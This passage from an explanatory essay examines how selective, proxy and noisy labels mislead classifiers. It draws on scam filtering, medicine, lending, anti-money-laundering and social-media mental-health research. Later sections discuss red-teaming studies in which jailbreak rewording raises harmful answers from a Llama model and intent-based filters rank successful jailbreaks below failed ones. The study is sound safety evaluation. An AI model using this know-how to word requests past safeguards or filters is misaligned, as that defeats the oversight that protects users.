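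Recording every blocked message as harmful errs in the opposite direction, giving 186 losses in 200, or 93%. The classifier then mostly learns to copy the old filter, including its mistakes. Doctors have run into this problem with patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors limited or withdrew life support or the patients died of another complication. Earlier researchers often labelled these unknown outcomes as bad, and their models largely learned when doctors tend to stop treatment.

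Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from three to five experts of each patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. These are informed guesses, and the experts may share the pessimism that led to the original decision. Training the model to follow the estimates more closely generally made it less accurate on the patients whose outcomes were known. It is hard to tell whether that means the estimates were wrong or that the two groups of patients differ.

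### When the observed cases are not a random sample

The marketplace's 30% estimate worked only because the filter chose the 20 messages at random. Suppose instead that staff choose the messages and can look up a seller's account history, which the classifier never receives. Half of the 200 messages come from established sellers and have a loss rate of 10%. The other half come from new accounts and have a loss rate of 50%, so the overall rate is still 30%. If staff release 20 messages from established sellers, the marketplace sees 2 losses and estimates a rate of 10%. A larger sample chosen the same way would make the marketplace more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

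Selection can also reverse a model's ranking, as Schubert and colleagues found with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Only some acute heart disease shows on an ECG. Doctors confirm the disease with an invasive test, choosing whom to test partly from symptoms and blood results that an ECG model lacks.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have the hidden kind of disease. Based on symptoms, doctors test 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Of the 170 patients tested, 80 (47%) are ill, compared with 20 (2.4%) of the 830 untested. Among patients with alarming ECGs, 30% have the visible kind of disease and another 10% have the hidden kind. Doctors test nearly all of them, so about 40% of those tested are ill. A model trained on tested patients will therefore rank a normal ECG as more dangerous than an alarming one,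 which is backwards for patients whom no doctor has tested yet.

Schubert and colleagues first produced the effect in a simulation where they calculated the ideal scores, so neither a better model nor more data would have removed it. They then trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone the invasive test. The models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 for predicting which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass. For predicting major cardiac events within 30 days in untested patients, their AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

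That comparison changes the outcome as well as the patients, since untested patients have no stent or bypass to predict. But the new outcome could still be predicted to some extent. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. The choice of event therefore matters more when labels are selective. A text-only scam classifier could fail in the same way if it is trained on losses that the text gives no sign of.

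### Random audits, weighting and bounds

The simplest remedy is to keep delivering a small random share of high-risk messages. The 20 random deliveries in the example are an audit of this kind. Their estimate is unbiased but rough, since 6 losses in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. The deliveries also cost six people money. A marketplace can refund them, but a hospital or a bank may find it much harder to justify a random decision.

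When staff choose which messages to release, weighting can sometimes correct for their selection. Suppose they release 20 of the 100 messages from established sellers, which lead to 2 losses, and 10 of the 100 from new accounts, which lead to 5. The raw loss rate is 7 in 30, or 23%. Each released message from an established seller represents five messages, and each from a new account represents ten. The weighted total is 2 × 5 + 5 × 10 = 60 losses in 200 messages, which recovers the true rate of 30%.

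*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) formally states the two conditions that weighting needs. First, selection must depend only on recorded features, so the marketplace has to know which sellers were established. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. An automatic filter that blocks everything above a threshold breaks the second condition, because no weight can make up for a group with no delivered messages.

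Even without any assumption about selection, the data bound the loss rate. With 6 losses among 20 delivered messages and 180 blocked messages with unknown outcomes, the rate lies between 6/200 (3%) and 186/200 (93%). These are the same figures that came from labelling every blocked message as harmless or as harmful, and each is right only if that label is correct for all 180.

Even bounds this wide can settle some comparisons. Liu, Molinari and Velez study whether an algorithm offers a defensible balance of accuracy and fairness between two groups. They measure accuracy by classification errors and fairness by whether both groups receive a given decision equally often. If the current algorithm fails their test under every possible set of missing outcomes, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

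### When predictions also change behaviour

A filter affects which outcomes are observed, and in practice it also changes the messages people send. Swindlers notice that messages about gift cards don't arrive and start writing "vouchers" instead. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that introducing a prediction system is itself a policy change, and that evaluators should measure its effects on decisions and outcomes as well as its accuracy.

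Researchers call the effect of a model on the population it predicts *performativity*. A common response is to retrain the model repeatedly on the newest data. Under certain mathematical conditions, this converges to a stable model, one that best fits the behaviour it produces. One condition is that people's behaviour does not shift too sharply when the model changes. The proof also assumes that the developer sees every outcome.

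Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can fail badly when the developer sees outcomes only for accepted cases. In their smallest example, every loan applicant would repay. A single feature is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest, and the score is the feature multiplied by a number θ between 0 and some maximum. The lender accepts scores of zero or more. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best θ would be 0, and it would accept everyone. With any θ above 0, only the +1 group gets loans. That group always repays, so retraining on accepted applicants pushes θ to its maximum. The lender keeps rejecting 90% of good customers while its records show a perfect repayment rate. Nobody in this example changes their behaviour, so the missing labels alone cause the failure.

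Their remedy retrains the model on actual outcomes for accepted applicants and against the worst case within an interval for the chance of repayment for rejected ones. The interval starts at 0% to 100% and narrows if similar applicants have similar chances. Suppose an accepted applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, and the chance can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between applicants. A rejected applicant one unit away must then have a chance between 65% and 95%.

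Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this method stays within a limited distance of the stable model, but not that it converges. They tested it in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, where credit scores rose or fell in response to the lender's model. The method came closer to the stable model than any alternative that lacked full labels. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely improved on training with accepted applicants alone. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with a model of the outcomes, diverged, perhaps because a fixed threshold leaves no chance of observing rejected applicants' outcomes.

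The main experiments assumed that the lender already knew how quickly repayment chances can change between applicants. A lender with a fixed threshold cannot learn this from accepted applicants, so in another experiment the researchers estimated it from a small group accepted at random. Even the more sophisticated method therefore seems to need something like an audit.

### Suspicious reports and confirmed laundering

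Anti-money-laundering teams have to choose between using *suspicious activity reports* and convictions as labels. Staff at a bank or insurer file a report when they think a case meets the legal threshold for telling the authorities, while a conviction means that a court found a crime. The report is closer to a rule-defined label and the conviction to an outcome-defined one. Banks have far more reports than convictions. American financial institutions filed 4.7 million reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

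Goldar and colleagues started from about 2.5 million Norwegian insurance claims that nobody had investigated. They kept one claim per customer and dropped more from periods with few investigations, which left several hundred thousand. To these they added 148 laundering claims, 1,582 fraud claims and 1,800 where investigators suspected fraud but lacked the evidence to go to the police. They measured how many of the laundering claims each model ranked in the top 2%, 4% and 6%, giving the middle figure double weight:

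| Training label | Laundering claims captured |
|---|---:|
| Laundering reports only | 53% |
| All investigated claims as one positive class | 65% |
| Separate classes for laundering, fraud and suspected fraud | 58% |
| Random ranking | 4% |

The broadest label worked best even though the test counted only laundering reports as correct. Goldar and colleagues suggest that the laundering-only model had too few training examples and that fraud and laundering claims have much in common. The broadest label's advantage was almost gone in the last test period (67% against 66%), when the laundering-only model had 119 past cases to train on, but it had not shrunk steadily before then. Each test period had only 29 laundering claims, so these differences are uncertain.

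All three models predict what the insurer's investigators will report, and the evidence behind those reports varies a lot in strength. One report concerned a sports car worth about $80,000 whose electronics matched a vehicle listed internationally as stolen. Another concerned a $2,000 television that a customer's company had bought, and the customer could not document its transfer to private ownership. Both count as laundering in the data. Goldar and colleagues searched public court records for the insurer's name and found no prosecution for laundering in any of the reported cases. They could have missed a judgment that didn't name the insurer, but they had no set of confirmed crimes on which to train an alternative model.

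OCBC's evaluation has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues report that analysts confirmed 89% of the new model's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Confirmed mules therefore rose from roughly 130 a month to 270. But some of the training labels also came from verdicts by the bank's investigators, and the analysts read a generated explanation of each alert while reviewing it, which could make them readier to agree. The figures show that the model finds accounts that analysts consider mules, but not how many of them a court would call launderers.

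Convictions are too rare to replace reports as labels. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, found an average of about 231 reports and one laundering conviction per 100,000 people per year in European Union countries between 2006 and 2016. Countries with more reports tended to have more convictions later, but the association became statistically insignificant once the researchers controlled for stable differences between countries and for trends over time. One possible reason is defensive reporting, in which banks file many weak reports because they fear fines for missing a case.

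Several things stop a bank from learning the outcome of a report. A financial intelligence unit has to pick out the report, investigators have to pursue it, and prosecutors have to build a case, which can take years. If the report helps convict someone of a different crime, such as fraud, a label based on laundering convictions would count it as a failure. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that banks are not allowed to tell customers about an alarm and generally get little feedback on the reports they file.

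Often the authorities don't have the information either. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that law enforcement agencies mostly did not record how bank reports affected their cases. A 2021 law required the Justice Department to give the Treasury annual statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied those statistics for its first annual report. The second report contained more data, but GAO (2024) still recommended that the department find a way to collect investigation outcomes across the government.

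Better feedback would help, but convictions would be an imperfect label even if every bank were told about them. Police and prosecutors choose which reports to pursue, so a missing conviction may mean that nobody investigated. A model that predicted convictions perfectly would therefore clear every launderer whom the authorities lacked the staff to pursue. If the model predicted reports instead, it would flag the television and miss any scheme that investigators don't recognise. The meaning of a report also depends on the law. Dutch banks currently report "unusual" activity and will switch to reporting "suspicious" activity in July 2027, according to the Dutch banking association, NVB.

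### Outcomes that a judge assigns

AI developers can avoid some of the selective-labels problem because they can rerun the model, whereas the marketplace cannot rerun a buyer's decision. A company that blocks a dangerous request can still run the model on it in private and see what the answer would have been. ProbGuard does this for the opening of an answer by sampling 16 continuations.

The developer observes only a text, so someone has to decide whether it counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of testing whether people can get a model to produce harmful output. Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work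 or counted as harmful whatever their classifier or judge model labeled that way.

Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The evaluators were a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different judging prompts. The first author also labelled every response under a written criterion and found 48 successes. The measured success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, and agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them failures. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that the first author had labelled as successes.

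Evaluators disagree partly because they apply different rules. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while another evaluator treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish *instruction compliance* (whether the model did what it was asked) from *harmful consequence* (whether the output could plausibly hurt someone). A search for refusal phrases comes close to measuring compliance alone, so it counts the pirate story as a success because the model did not refuse.

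The paper's own criterion combines the two according to the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a response succeeds if it supplies the requested steps, even if they would not work. For fake news, it must also be believable enough to do harm. This is a sensible compromise, but "success" then means different things in different rows of the data. A filter trained on these labels would in effect learn a content policy that blocks weapons instructions even when they don't work but allows fake news that is unconvincing.

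Other disagreements came from plain errors or arbitrary settings. OpenAI's moderation classifier receives only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. One judging prompt produced scores from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only scores of 5 did. The choice of classifier can change which model looks safer. The success rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's classifier, but 4.4% and 1.9% with a classifier from the HarmBench test suite. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

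Those human labels come from one person, so they are only a reference point. A written criterion also cannot supply knowledge that the annotator lacks. Wan and colleagues found that someone who can program can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history because it sounds plausible.

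## What a classifier learns from each kind of label

Training pushes a classifier's score towards the probability of a positive label given the input, P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X is whatever the classifier receives and Y is the recorded label. Suppose 100 messages have identical text and 30 of them led to a loss. The classifier has to give all 100 the same score. The usual training penalty, log loss, is −log(score) for a positive example and −log(1 − score) for a negative one. The average penalty over the 100 messages is lowest when the score is 0.3, the actual share of losses. It is 0.61 at that score, compared with 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.1.

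With a rule label, nearly all 100 messages would get the same label, because the text either asks for outside payment or doesn't. The probability is then close to 0 or 1 for most messages, so a good enough classifier can be right almost every time. This is only true if annotators and the classifier see the same context.

An outcome depends on much more than the text. The same offer of a discount for a bank transfer may come from an honest seller or a scammer. One buyer pays, another asks a relative first, and a third buyer's bank stops the transfer.

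With AI models, the outcome also depends on which model answers, so no single score per prompt could be right for every model. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts. Of those, 159 got a harmful answer from exactly one model, and only 18 got one from all seven.

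Chance also affects the label, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Luo and colleagues compared three models on the same harmful requests. With one answer per model, the models' results differed on 64% of requests, but chance alone would have produced differences on about 54%. With five answers per model, counting any harmful answer as a success, the results differed on 81% of requests, against 29% from chance. So the choice of model makes a real difference, but a label based on a single answer mostly hides it.

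### How accurate a perfect model could be

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a standard formula to separate two sources of prediction error:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among cases with the same recorded features. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those cases. More training data or a better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. Reducing irreducible error requires changing the task, by recording new features or choosing a different outcome.

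Lundberg and colleagues drew their evidence from a study of thousands of American families. Hundreds of researchers had tried to predict children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey answers collected up to age 9. The best model explained 19% of the variance. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for one boy, who reported 1.75. That term he had moved his online schooling to the basement, where he often played video games, which no survey at age 9 could have recorded.

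In the marketplace's invented sample, 10 of the 100 messages that asked for outside payment led to losses, as did 5 of the other 900. If nothing else in the text helps to predict a loss, the best possible model gives the first group a score of 0.10 and the second a score of about 0.006. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but the model's AUROC is only 0.79 and it explains about 5% of the variance in losses. If it flags the first group, 90% of the flagged messages will be harmless. On the rule label, the best possible model working from the same texts would have an AUROC of 1.

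This makes it misleading to compare a loss model's accuracy directly with a rule model's. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes a fairer measure called completeness, which is the reduction in error a model achieves divided by the largest reduction its inputs allow. By this measure, a loss model that explained only 4% of the variance in the marketplace's losses would be about 74% complete.

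In practice, nobody knows the limit. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object that "irreducible" error is irreducible only with the information now available, and that researchers can't tell how much of it better measurement would remove. Suppose the marketplace adds the age of the seller's account and finds that 20 of the 100 outside-payment messages came from new accounts and led to 8 of the 10 losses. A model that flags those 20 has a precision of 40%, four times the previous limit. Lundberg and colleagues would call this a new task, so the disagreement is largely about wording. Both papers imply that a team with a mediocre loss model should look for better inputs as well as better algorithms.

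For an AI filter, the most useful extra input is the answer itself. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers to predict whether an answer would be harmful and tested them with and without the answer. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score the base rate of 0.036. Four of the classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the full answer. The fifth, based on Llama Guard, went from 0.05 to 0.89. The comparison probably understates how well a classifier can predict harm from the prompt alone, because all five were trained on prompts and answers together. The first 30% of the answer was enough to reach roughly 85–95% of the full-answer score. As a classifier sees more of the answer, its target gradually changes from outcome-defined to rule-defined.

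### What a threshold means

A calibrated loss probability can be compared directly with costs. Suppose a successful scam costs $200 and blocking a message costs the marketplace $5 in lost fees and annoyed users. If p is the probability of a loss when the message is delivered, blocking pays when

p × $200 > $5, or p > 0.025

An outside-payment message has an expected loss of 0.10 × $200 = $20, so the marketplace should block it. Any other message has an expected loss of about $1.11, so the marketplace should let it through. At this threshold, blocking can be worthwhile even if 39 of every 40 blocked messages would have done no harm. The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. For a $2,000 camera it is 0.0025, so the marketplace should block even messages that don't ask for outside payment.

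A violation score supports no such calculation by itself. Even if it is well calibrated, it gives no information about how often a violation leads to a loss. To convert the violation score s into a loss probability, the marketplace needs loss rates for messages that break the rule and messages that don't:

p = s × 0.10 + (1 − s) × 0.0056

With these rates, p reaches 0.025 when s is about 0.21. But the two rates come from outcome data, so the marketplace still has to collect it. The formula also assumes that all rule-breaking messages are equally dangerous, whatever their score. If the most blatant violations scare buyers off, a message with a score of 0.95 may be less likely to cause a loss than one with a score of 0.6, and a single threshold on s will block the wrong messages.

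A violation score is enough when the cost comes from the violation itself. If a regulator fines the marketplace $1,000 for every prohibited message it delivers, the same arithmetic gives a threshold of 0.005 on the violation score, whether or not a buyer loses money.

Both calculations depend on calibration, which can fail when the inputs change. Luo and colleagues corrected a score for harmful intent, reducing its calibration error on familiar data from 0.045 to 0.009. On WildJailbreak, a separate set of prompts, the same correction reduced the error from 0.366 to 0.146. A threshold of 0.025 means little when the average error is 0.146.

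### Scoring each target against the other

Now suppose the marketplace has two perfect classifiers, one for each label, and tests each on the other's target. The rule classifier flags all 100 outside-payment messages, which include 10 of the 15 losses. The loss predictor flags the 15 messages that led to losses, 10 of which break the rule. (A real loss predictor could not be this good, for the reasons above.)

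| Classifier | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect rule classifier | Losses | 10% | 67% |
| Perfect loss predictor | Rule violations | 67% | 10% |

The figures swap places because both rows describe the same 10 messages, divided by 100 in one case and 15 in the other. Neither classifier makes mistakes on its own target, so more training on the same labels can't improve these results.

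Real data can look similar. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 prompts and the answers GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 gave with content filtering turned off. Annotators judged prompts and answers separately, on the same four-point severity scale. Treating a harmful prompt as a prediction of a harmful answer gives a precision of 12.8% and a recall of 77.3%. Precision is low because the models usually refused or toned down what the prompt asked for.

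The missing recall comes from 32 harmful answers to prompts that annotators had labelled safe. Of these, 29 had the lowest level of harm, 3 the middle level and none the highest. On this data, a company that cares mainly about severe harm would therefore lose less by checking only prompts than the recall figure suggests. Hu and colleagues had annotators write the prompts to cover every category and severity, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

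Mishra and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship. In their 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers, the prompt's label and the answer's label agreed only 50.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but under 4% of the answers were harmful. Part of this gap comes from how the source datasets define "malicious". In two of them, which supplied about 84% of the malicious prompts, it means a prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions. An injection can ask for something harmless, such as a poem in place of a translation. The low agreement reflects two different rules as well as the difference between a rule and an outcome.

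### A score for intent tested on actual answers

Luo and colleagues found that the prompts with the highest scores were less dangerous than lower-scoring ones, so the ranking does not make up for the low precision.

The researchers compute their score from attention inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, before it writes anything. They insert a short marker at a fixed place in the model's instructions and record how much attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) the marker receives. A separate classifier turns these measurements into a score. It learned from 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, labeled by intent, with no information about how any model had responded. On new prompts from the same collection, its AUROC was 0.985.

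For the main test, the researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and prepared two versions of each, one plain and one reworded to get around a model's safeguards. They used five kinds of rewording and spread them evenly over harmful and harmless requests, so that the rewording did not indicate intent. Llama then answered the requests without the marker, and Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as harmful or harmless.

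| | Plain | Reworded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful answers to 100 harmful requests | 5 | 27 |
| AUROC for intent (harmful against harmless requests) | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for outcome (successful against failed harmful requests) | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Rewording the harmful requests made them more than five times as likely to succeed and lowered the harm scores the classifier gave them. Of the reworded requests, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. Pairing each success with each failure gives 1,971 pairs, and the successful request had the higher score in only about 22% of them. The share is even lower for plain requests, but only five of those succeeded.

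The researchers then used the score as a filter. They set thresholds that should have blocked 5% or 10% of harmless prompts:

| | 5% setting | 10% setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless prompts blocked | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Failed harmful requests blocked | 42.5% (31 of 73) | 80.8% (59 of 73) |
| Successful harmful requests blocked | 14.8% (4 of 27) | 29.6% (8 of 27) |

At the 5% setting, 65 of the 100 harmful requests got through, and 23 of those succeeded. The success rate rose from 27% among all harmful requests before filtering to 35% among those that got through. The filter still cut the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. Random blocking that lost the same share of harmless prompts would have prevented only one or two.

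Of the successful requests that got through the filter, Luo and colleagues attribute 53% to weaknesses the filter already had with plain requests, 23% to the general drop in scores after rewording, and 24% to the reversed order. At the 10% setting, the reversal's share rises to 53%, because the stricter threshold removes many of the ordinary misses and the order of the remaining requests matters more.

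### Training the same measurements on outcomes

Although the intent score failed, the model's internal state does contain information about whether a request will succeed. The researchers trained a new classifier on the same internal measurements, using the observed outcomes as labels, and tested it only on requests it had not seen in any version. Its AUROC on the reworded harmful requests was 0.930. When it blocked as many harmful requests as the intent filter, 6.2% of the harmful requests that got through succeeded, compared with 35% for the intent filter.

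The new classifier might have learned only which kinds of rewording work best. Luo and colleagues therefore left each kind of rewording out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it, which lowered the AUROC to 0.875. They also compared the classifier with a baseline that used the success rate of each kind of rewording. The baseline's AUROC was 0.156 lower, so the internal measurements seem to contain information about individual requests as well.

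Results were weaker on 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, which have more varied wording. A classifier trained and tested on outcomes for these prompts had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.651 for one that used only the words of the prompt. The researchers trained a new classifier for this test, so the 0.725 doesn't measure how well the first outcome classifier carries over to new data. They cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on successful attacks did worse than chance on unfamiliar types of attack.

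*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures transfer more directly. It uses a model's internal state just after the first token of an answer to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. The researchers trained and tested it on five datasets and two models. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, F1 averaged about 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other four, the averages fell to 0.52 and 0.63. Even these figures may be too high, because they kept only answers on which three judge models agreed. Training on outcomes gives a classifier the right target, but what it learns can be quite specific to one model and one collection of prompts.

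### How far the reversal holds

The outcome AUROC of 0.220 has a wide 95% confidence interval (0.109 to 0.343) because the main test had only 27 successes, but the whole interval is below 0.5. The result also held in several checks. Sampling five new answers to each request gave AUROCs between 0.202 and 0.252. Four other ways of reading Llama's internal state, including one that inserted no marker, gave AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248.

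The judge is a bigger concern, because no person checked the outcome labels. A second judge model, Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 successes, all among the 27 that Llama Guard had counted. The kappa between the two judges was 0.61. The intent score's outcome AUROC was 0.220 under both judges, but the outcome-trained classifier's fell from 0.930 to 0.883 under the second. With only 14 successes, the researchers could no longer tell whether that classifier had learned anything beyond which kinds of rewording work.

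The reversal did not appear on every model. For answers from Mistral-7B, the same score had an outcome AUROC of 0.491, which is about chance. Mistral gave harmful answers to 68 of the 100 plain requests and 70 of the reworded ones, so rewording hardly changed the number of harmful answers. Recomputing the score from Mistral's own internal state gave an AUROC of 0.470. On Qwen2.5-7B the AUROC was 0.163, but only 10 requests had succeeded.

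Luo and colleagues also tried seven stronger, automated attack methods on Llama and judged each with both judge models. Of the 14 resulting AUROCs, 6 were clearly below chance, several were close to 0.5, and none was clearly above chance. Including the nine combinations of three scores and three models, 12 of 23 results were clearly below chance. But all 23 draw on one pool of 200 requests, and the researchers estimate that they amount to about 2.5 independent tests.

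Llama Guard, used as a prompt filter, separated harmful from harmless reworded requests well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but its outcome AUROC was only 0.507. It probably gave nearly all the harmful requests the same verdict, so it barely ranked them in either direction. On the WildJailbreak prompts, its outcome AUROC was 0.625, compared with 0.359 for the score from Llama's internal state. A classifier trained to recognise harmful content can therefore be somewhat useful for predicting outcomes, though Llama Guard 3 was also the judge in these tests, which may have helped it.

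There is good evidence that a high AUROC for intent does not guarantee a useful ranking of outcomes. The evidence on whether the ranking will usually be reversed is weaker, because that seems to depend on the model, the attack and the filter.

### How a good classifier can put the harmful requests in the wrong order

A score with a perfect intent AUROC can have any outcome AUROC, even a low one, because the two measures share no pairs of requests. The intent AUROC compares harmful requests with harmless ones, while the outcome AUROC compares harmful requests with each other.

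Take an invented set of 100 harmless requests, 80 blunt harmful ones and 20 disguised harmful ones:

| Requests | Number | Score | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 100 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Disguised harmful | 20 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Blunt harmful | 80 | 0.9 | 4 |

Every harmful request scores above every harmless one, so the intent AUROC is 1. Among the harmful requests, most successes score 0.6 and most failures score 0.9, so the outcome AUROC is 0.20. If an evaluator adds the 100 harmless requests to the failures, as a test on mixed traffic would, the outcome AUROC rises to 0.63 and no longer shows that harmful requests that fail usually score higher than those that succeed. Evaluators therefore need to check the ranking of the harmful requests separately.

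The example assumes that the model under attack refuses blunt requests more often than disguised ones. This is plausible because developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful, and blunt requests do. A filter that relies on the same signs of harm will mostly block requests the model would have refused anyway. Mistral fits this account because it refuses few blunt requests, so the filter has few refusals to duplicate.

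Luo and colleagues similarly suggest that rewording may weaken the internal features that an intent classifier relies on and separately change the processes that determine whether the model complies. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments don't identify the cause, but they did rule out some simpler explanations. For example, reworded prompts are longer, which draws attention away from the marker, but the reversal remained after the researchers corrected for this.

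The same pattern could arise in the marketplace. If buyers recognise and ignore the crudest scams, a classifier trained on the written rule will give its highest scores to messages that rarely cost anyone money.

### An earlier case: proxies for a diagnosis

Researchers who study mental health on social media faced a similar problem years earlier. They wanted to recognise people with a psychiatric illness from their posts, but few had access to patients' records, so they used proxies such as users' public statements that they had been diagnosed. A diagnosis resembles a rule label in that clinicians make it by applying written criteria, and it is not an outcome in the sense of a later event. But as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the question is whether success on the training label carries over to what people care about.

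In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested three proxies for schizophrenia. For each proxy, they trained a classifier to distinguish Twitter users with that label from similar users without it. They trained a fourth classifier on posts by clinically diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers. Then they tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 other volunteers.

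| Training label | People with the label | AUROC on the training label | AUROC on patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Follows a schizophrenia support group | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| States that they have a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Makes a statement that psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that did best on its own label did worst on patients, and the one trained on the fewest examples did best on patients. The errors help explain this. The classifier trained on followers of the support group treated "mental health", "stigma" and "illness" as signs of schizophrenia, and swearing as a sign of its absence. These words distinguish people who publicly discuss mental health, including carers and charity workers, but many patients never mention their illness online. One patient posted mainly about travel and hobbies, and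 even the classifier trained on psychiatrist-approved statements labelled that person healthy.

The test had only 20 patients and 9 volunteers, so random guessing would give an AUROC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests this size. Only the 0.20 is clearly worse than chance, and the 0.38 could easily be a random result.

The classifiers' training data differed in platform as well as in labels. The three proxy classifiers learned from public Twitter accounts, whereas 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook, mostly from private accounts. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language on the two platforms was equivalent, citing similarity scores of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. Yet they treat a score of 0.907 between the support group's followers and the patients as a sign of an important difference. The two calculations used somewhat different text, but the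 platform could plausibly explain part of the drop. The classifier trained on patients had the advantage that its training data came from the same platforms as the test data.

Later work supports the general concern but does not repeat this experiment. *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, a systematic review, found that most studies had no clinical diagnoses and reported good to excellent accuracy, while the two that had diagnoses reported the most conservative results. Proxy labels are still common, and *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) lists them among the field's usual limitations.

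Researchers may not need clinical labels for every participant to find out whether a proxy works. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) recommends comparing the proxy with an established clinical outcome, even if only for some participants. A marketplace could similarly follow up on a few hundred messages to learn what happened to the buyers, then check whether its rule scores rank the messages that cost buyers money near the top.

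## Errors in the labels

The marketplace examples have mostly assumed that every label was correct by its own definition. Real datasets contain *label noise*, meaning that some recorded labels are wrong by that definition. Rule labels usually have errors in both directions, because an annotator may wrongly flag a borderline message or wrongly let it pass. Errors in outcome labels are mostly real losses recorded as "no loss". A few buyers may invent a loss to get a refund, but far more real losses probably go unreported.

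### Errors in both directions

Suppose annotators wrongly flag a share r0 of the messages that obey the rule and miss a share r1 of those that break it. In a group of similar messages, a share p break the rule. Annotators flag (1 − r1) of these and r0 of the others, so

observed rate = (1 − r1) × p + r0 × (1 − p) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) × p

With r0 = 0.05 and r1 = 0.20, a true rate of 0.5 appears as 0.425. The observed rate always lies between 0.05 and 0.80. A classifier trained on these labels learns the observed rates, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.6.

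Label errors don't change the ranking of messages if r0 and r1 are the same for every message and add up to less than 1, because a message with a higher true rate then always has a higher observed rate. With enough data, the classifier will rank messages as well as one trained on perfect labels, even though its probabilities are wrong.

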